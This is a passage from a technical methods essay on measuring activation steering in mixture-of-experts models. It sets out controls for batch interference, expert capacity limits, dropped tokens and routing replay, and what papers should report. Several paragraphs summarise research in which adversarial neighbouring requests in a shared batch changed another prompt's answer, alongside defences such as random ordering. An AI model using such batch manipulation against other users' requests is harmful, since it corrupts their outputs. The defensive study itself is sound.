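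Statisticians call this interference between units. Most methods for estimating a treatment's effect assume that treating one unit doesn't change the outcome of another. Vaccines break this assumption because a vaccinated person also protects their neighbours. Vaccine researchers therefore measure the direct effect by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in groups with the same vaccination rate, and the indirect effect by comparing unvaccinated people in groups with different rates.

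*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) applies this framework to data points in a training run, where one model learns from all of them, so any point can affect the outcome for another. No published work appears to have applied it to steering in a shared batch, so the following mapping is an inference: the batch is the group, the fixed-batch effect is a direct effect, and the spillover is an indirect effect.

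The direct effect of steering a token and the effect of steering the other tokens can cancel out. In the expert-choice batch of 1,024 tokens, the target expert has 128 places, and steering lifts a token above all unsteered ones. Steering one random token alone raises its chance of a place from 12.5% to 100%, a direct effect of 87.5 points. If the researcher already steers all the other tokens, an unsteered token has no chance, and steering it as well raises its chance to 12.5%. This direct effect of 12.5 points only offsets the 12.5 points the token lost when the others were steered, which is why steering the whole batch does not change which tokens the expert takes. A reported effect therefore means little unless the paper states how many other tokens the researcher steered.

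### Logging requests and admissions

To separate these effects by routing, an experiment must record both the assignments the router chose and the ones that were carried out. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI that records both. The software counts requested routes, which are the assignments in each token's top k, separately from kept routes, which are the assignments left after the capacity limit. Dropping the excess can make the kept counts look well balanced even when the requested counts are not. The requested counts include the dropped assignments, so they don't measure the work that the experts did.

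The two counts give the share of dropped requests:

drop fraction = (requested − kept) / requested

With k = 2, a batch of 100 tokens makes 200 requests to experts. If the program drops 20 of those requests, the drop fraction is 10% whether 20 tokens lost one expert each or 10 tokens lost both. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many tokens lost at least one expert, how many lost all k, and how much gate weight the dropping removed.

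Even when a model drops only a small fraction of tokens, losing one of them can change its answer. In the Mixtral experiment of Hayes and colleagues, one expert had room for 38 tokens and initially held 37 from the other prompts in the batch and one from the arithmetic prompt. The answer to the arithmetic prompt changed when tokens from the other prompts filled all 38 places. Hayes and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of that one token and to the changes in routing that followed at later layers.

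The log should record steered tokens separately from the others. A steered token can miss the target expert because the router doesn't select it or because the expert is full, and these problems have different remedies. Suppose the target enters the top k for 80% of steered tokens, but the expert has room for only half of those, so 40% of steered tokens reach it. A stronger steering vector could raise the 80%, but the additional tokens would compete for the same places. The log should also record the delivered gate weight, since Athmaram and colleagues found that a target with a small weight had no effect.

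Olmo-core also shows why a log needs to include requests for experts other than the target. Its limit applies to each device as a whole, so all the experts on a device share the same places. When requests exceed the limit, the program goes through the device's experts in a fixed order and admits requests until the places run out. Suppose a device has 100 places and four experts with 25 requests each, and steering moves 30 more requests to the target from experts on other devices. If the target comes first in the order, all 55 of its requests are admitted, the third expert loses 5 and the fourth loses all 25. If the target comes last, only 25 of its 55 requests are admitted and the other three experts lose nothing. A researcher who logged only the target would see all its requests admitted in the first case and miss the 30 assignments displaced from the other experts.

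### The same neighbours, or many different ones

The simplest control is to batch the prompt with the same other texts, in the same order, in both the steered and unsteered runs. The difference between the two runs is then the fixed-batch effect. This needs no extra runs, but the result holds only for that batch. Even moving the prompt within the batch can change the result, as it did in the Mixtral test with the prompt at the front.

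During free generation, the steered and unsteered batches become different if steering changes the length of an answer. One remedy is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed text, rather than comparing generated answers. Another is to record the neighbours' tokens in the unsteered run, feed them to the model in the steered run, and keep every request in the batch for a set number of steps. This keeps the neighbours' text and number the same in both runs, though their internal states can still change through spillover.

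An experiment can instead estimate the average effect of steering by drawing the neighbours and their order at random. Each random batch should be run both with and without steering, so that the comparison within a batch stays exact. Hayes and colleagues recommend random ordering as a defence against hostile requests. After they randomised the order, random search no longer found neighbours that changed the answer. For sensitive queries, they suggest running the prompt with the batch in two different orders and investigating if the outputs differ greatly. Routing still depends on the batch after randomising, but the fixed error becomes variation that a researcher can measure.

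Estimating a success rate across random batches takes many runs. If steering one prompt succeeds in 12 of 20 random batches, the estimated success rate is 60% with a standard error of 11 points, and reducing that error to 5 points takes about 96 batches. Prompts in the same batch share the same conditions, so each added prompt provides less information than an independent one would. If outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, then 320 prompts in ten batches of 32 provide about as much information as 78 independent prompts (320 divided by 1 + 31 × 0.1).

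Different kinds of text fill different experts, so the researcher should also draw the rest of the batch from the kind of traffic the result is meant to cover.

### One steered text, or all of them

Most steering experiments apply the vector to every prompt in the batch, which is efficient but steers the other prompts along with the one being measured. To find out how much this matters, a researcher can run the same batch twice, steering only one prompt the first time and all of them the second, and compare that prompt's results. The difference is the effect of steering the others. In a dropless model it should be zero apart from rounding.

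Steering only one text per batch uses a lot of compute, since a batch of 32 gives one steered answer instead of 32. Comparing the other 31 answers with a run in which no text is steered measures the spillover, which is the effect of steering one text on the others. Published experiments have not measured it. A design that needs less compute steers a random half of the texts in each batch and repeats this with other shares, such as a tenth and nine-tenths. If the effect of steering changes with the share, the texts are interfering with each other.

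### Enough room for every token

Removing the capacity limit from a token-choice model shows what steering does when every requested expert processes the token. A capacity factor of E/k has the same effect because it gives each expert room for every token in the batch. That factor is 4 for Mixtral but 16 for a model with 128 experts and k = 8, and a program that reserves memory for every place may run out. A smaller factor can work in practice if the log shows that nothing was dropped in any run, including steered runs. Tao and colleagues describe their limit as nearly dropless on the usual distribution of requests, but steering can change that distribution.

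This control doesn't work for expert choice, where a larger capacity gives each token more experts on average. If every expert has room for the whole batch, every expert processes every token, so steering can't change the selection. The researcher can instead replace the ranking with stored cut-offs, although this also changes the effect of steering all tokens. For shared expert loading, the researcher can switch the method off.

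### A random vector of the same size

Steering with a random vector of the same size tests whether the direction matters or whether any disturbance of that size would produce the same effect. Under a capacity limit, this control also removes part of the batch effect, as a random expert path does.

But matching the length is not enough. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a random vector has on average 6% of its squared length (128/2,048) in the directions that affect the router's scores. A steering vector may have much more there. The random vector would then reroute fewer tokens, and the researcher would attribute to the steering direction a difference that overflow caused. To avoid this, the researcher can split the steering vector into the part that affects the router and the part that doesn't, and draw a random replacement of equal length for each.

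Even with matched lengths, one random vector may send tokens to a busy expert and another to an idle one, so the comparison needs many random vectors, each tested in its own run. When the intervention acts on router logits instead, the equivalent control promotes a random expert. That expert should have about as many unsteered requests as the target expert in the same batch, which can be checked in the log.

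### A zero vector and fixed arithmetic

Running the steering code with a vector of zeros shows how much the results vary without steering. If the batch is the same as in an ordinary run, any difference comes from the code, which may, for example, change the number format. If the other tokens in the batch also change, the difference measures the effect of rounding in a dropless model, and the combined effect of rounding and competition for places in the experts in a capped model.

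Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, used a similar control on dense models. They ran each text alone twice, then in a batch. The most likely next token never differed between the two solo runs, so they could attribute changes in the batched run to batching. With a small Qwen model and a batch of 32, the most likely token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in the more precise float16, and at none in 32-bit arithmetic. In a separate float16 run, every change occurred where the scores of the top two tokens were within 0.05 of each other.

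The control has to use the same text lengths and batch sizes as the main experiment. With texts of 256 tokens, batching changed the gap between the two highest scores at about 54% of positions. With texts of 512 tokens it changed none, because the software added the numbers in the same order. A researcher who ran the zero-vector control only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that rounding had no effect. These figures come from models without routers, so they don't include cases where rounding changes which experts the router picks.

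An experiment can use batch-invariant kernels to remove the rounding differences instead of measuring them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, well below that of Thinking Machines Lab's version. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V3 among the models tested with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Both programs also accept a sampling seed, which SGLang can set separately for each request, so an experiment can sample tokens instead of always taking the most likely one.

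An experimenter can also use the kernels to test whether a server is dropless. If the arithmetic no longer depends on the batch, but the same unsteered prompt still gets different token probabilities with different neighbours, something else in the system depends on the batch. A capacity limit or shared loading would be an obvious candidate. Identical results are weaker evidence that the server is dropless, because the experts may have had room for every token in the batches tested.

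### Replaying recorded experts

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed a practical way to hold expert choices fixed. In this kind of training, a serving program generates answers, and a separate training program recalculates the probability of each token before updating the model. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to process the same answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in both programs. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Comparing a steered run in one program with an unsteered run in another would therefore mix the effect of steering with differences between the programs, even with identical weights and text.

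Their method, Rollout Routing Replay, records the experts that the router selects in the serving program and makes the training program use them. Let I_e be 1 if the record contains expert e and 0 if it doesn't, and let r_e be the logit in the new run. The weight of expert e is then

g_e = I_e exp(r_e) / Σ_j I_j exp(r_j)

The record determines which experts run, while the new run supplies their inputs and weights. Replay roughly halved the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two programs' predictions differed, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for a dense model. It slowed training by 3.45%. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping its reinforcement learning stable. *Relax* (2026), again with Qwen3-30B-A3B, found that replay reduced a different measure of the mismatch by about 38%.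 So replay removes the differences in expert choice but not all numerical differences.

None of these works steers a model, but the same technique can separate the direct effect of a steering vector from the effect of rerouting. Replaying the unsteered run's experts in a steered run shows what the vector does without rerouting, much as Zhang and colleagues restored Mixtral's original routing. The reverse replay, with the steered run's experts and no vector, shows the effect of rerouting alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trait appears in 20% of answers without steering, 50% with steering, 65% with the vector and the original experts, and 15% with the new experts and no vector. The vector would then increase the trait mainly through what it adds to the hidden state, while the change of experts would reduce it.

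A researcher can also record which experts a token uses in a steered run and replay those choices when the token runs in another batch. The other tokens in that batch then cannot affect it through routing.

In a model with a capacity limit, the record must contain only the experts that processed each token, and the replay must bypass the limit. Otherwise, the limit may drop a token from an expert that the record assigns to it. The methods from reinforcement learning don't deal with this. Ma and colleagues record exactly k experts for each token, and *Router Drift Control* (2026), which analyses how replay affects training, assumes that the program drops no tokens. The formula above also rescales the weights of the remaining experts, which a program like GShard doesn't do after dropping an expert. Recording and replaying the weights that were actually applied avoids this error, but it also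 removes any effect that steering has through those weights.

Replay works only if both runs use the same text. Once a steered answer diverges from the recorded one, the record no longer matches the steered answer's tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the training program runs the model on finished answers. A steering experiment can avoid it too by measuring the probability of a fixed continuation.

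The record is also large, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes it as easy to replay but hard to move around. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and uses k = 8 experts in each, so every token adds 384 expert numbers to the record. At one byte per number, 20 million tokens take 7.7 gigabytes. SGLang can return these numbers with the generated text, so researchers who use it don't need to write the recording code.

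Servers often store the internal states of a prompt's opening and reuse them when another request starts with the same words. Ma and colleagues also store the expert choices, reasoning that the router should give identical results for the same opening. This is reasonable in a dropless model, but under a capacity limit the stored states would carry the influence of an earlier batch into the new one, or even the influence of steering into an unsteered run. The researcher should switch this reuse off or clear the stored states between runs.

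### Why a batch of one is not neutral

Running each prompt alone controls for the batch in a dropless model, apart from rounding. In a model with a capacity limit, the prompt's own tokens still compete with one another for places in each expert. A prompt of 1,000 tokens can fill the target expert by itself, and adding a long instruction at the start can take places from the question that follows.

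Testing a prompt alone creates a different problem during decoding, because a capacity formula that rounds down, like that of He and colleagues, can leave a single token with no routed expert. If each expert has at least one place, the limit never applies to a single token, because a token can't request the same expert twice. Tao and colleagues round up and set a minimum of one, though for a device's whole budget. The same nominal limit can therefore block all steering towards an expert or none of it, depending on how the code rounds and whether it sets a minimum. With a minimum of one place per expert, a prompt tested alone could lose access to its target expert while the model reads the prompt, then have access at every step of the answer.

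A batch of one is also a special case under expert choice, where every expert may process the token, and under Opportunistic Expert Activation, where the token has only its own k₀ experts. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes an extreme case, where the router must give all experts equal total weight over the batch. With a single input, each of n experts then gets a weight of 1/n whatever the router's scores are, so steering could not change the weights. The paper concludes that routing at inference should depend only on the input's own scores.

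A batch of one is still useful as one condition among several, because comparing it with full batches shows how much the other requests change the effect of steering.

### A two-by-two example

To separate the effect of steering from the loss caused by dropped tokens, a researcher can run the same prompts with and without steering, and with and without the capacity limit. All four runs use the same other tokens in the batch, in the same order.

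Suppose k = 1 and each answer depends on one token at one layer. Without steering, the limit keeps 2% of these tokens from reaching their expert. With steering, the router picks the target expert for all of them, but only half reach it. The table shows how often a trait appears for two invented vectors.

| | No limit, unsteered | No limit, steered | Limit, unsteered | Limit, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
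| Vector A | 20% | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Vector B | 20% | 20% | 21% | 45% |

With the limit, vector A raises the rate by 25 points and vector B by 24, so they look almost equally good. Without it, vector A raises the rate by 50 points and vector B has no effect. Vector A works through the target expert, and the limit blocks half of its effect. Vector B's 24-point increase comes entirely from overflow, because in this example a token that loses its expert shows the trait 70% of the time.

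The interaction expresses this in one number:

interaction = (steered − unsteered, with the limit) − (steered − unsteered, without it)

The difference is 25 − 50 = −25 points for vector A and 24 − 0 = +24 points for vector B. The two capped runs alone aren't enough to calculate it.

A log of admitted experts would support the same conclusion. For vector A, the trait would appear in 70% of answers whose token reached the target and 20% of the rest, and for vector B the figures would be reversed. But the uncapped runs are better evidence, because the limit doesn't drop tokens at random. Early tokens or those with high gate weights may be more likely to get through, and they might behave differently anyway.

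The unsteered neighbours' results in the same four runs measure the spillover. If the neighbours answer 90% of their questions correctly in both uncapped runs, 89% with the limit alone and 80% with the limit and steering, the limit lowers their accuracy by one point and the steering lowers it by nine more. A change between the two uncapped runs too large to be explained by rounding would mean that the model wasn't dropless.

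Hayes and colleagues tested four similar conditions on their arithmetic prompt, using adversarial neighbours instead of steering. They recorded the ordinary answer, confirmed that adding the limit didn't change it, found neighbours that did change it under the limit, and confirmed that the attack failed without the limit. The same experiment can be used to test a steering vector with few changes.

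The design needs twice as many runs as an ordinary comparison, and enough memory for the runs without a capacity limit. The results are also harder to interpret for a model trained with a limit, because removing it lets tokens use experts that would have been full during training. Repeating the test at several capacity factors helps with this problem. If the effect of steering levels off once the log shows no dropped requests, dropping is a likely explanation for the smaller effect at tighter limits.

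### What a paper should report

For a dropless model, a sentence naming the program, its version, the number format and the batch size is usually enough. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty would add the text lengths, since they found that the rate of changed tokens means nothing without them. A paper on a batch-dependent model should report:

- the routing rule, including the capacity factor, how the program rounds it, any minimum, and whether the limit applies to an expert, a device or a group of tokens
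- which tokens a full expert keeps, and whether the program drops or reroutes the others
- where the neighbours came from, how many there were, how the program ordered them, and whether they were the same in the steered and unsteered runs
- the share of tokens steered, their positions, and whether the vector enters before or after normalisation
- requested and admitted assignments, separately for steered and unsteered tokens, with the number of tokens that lost one expert or all of them and the gate weight they lost
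- the number of different batches and the variation between them, separately from the variation between prompts and random seeds
- the results for unsteered texts that shared a batch with steered ones
- how the program spread the experts over devices, and whether it reused stored prompt states
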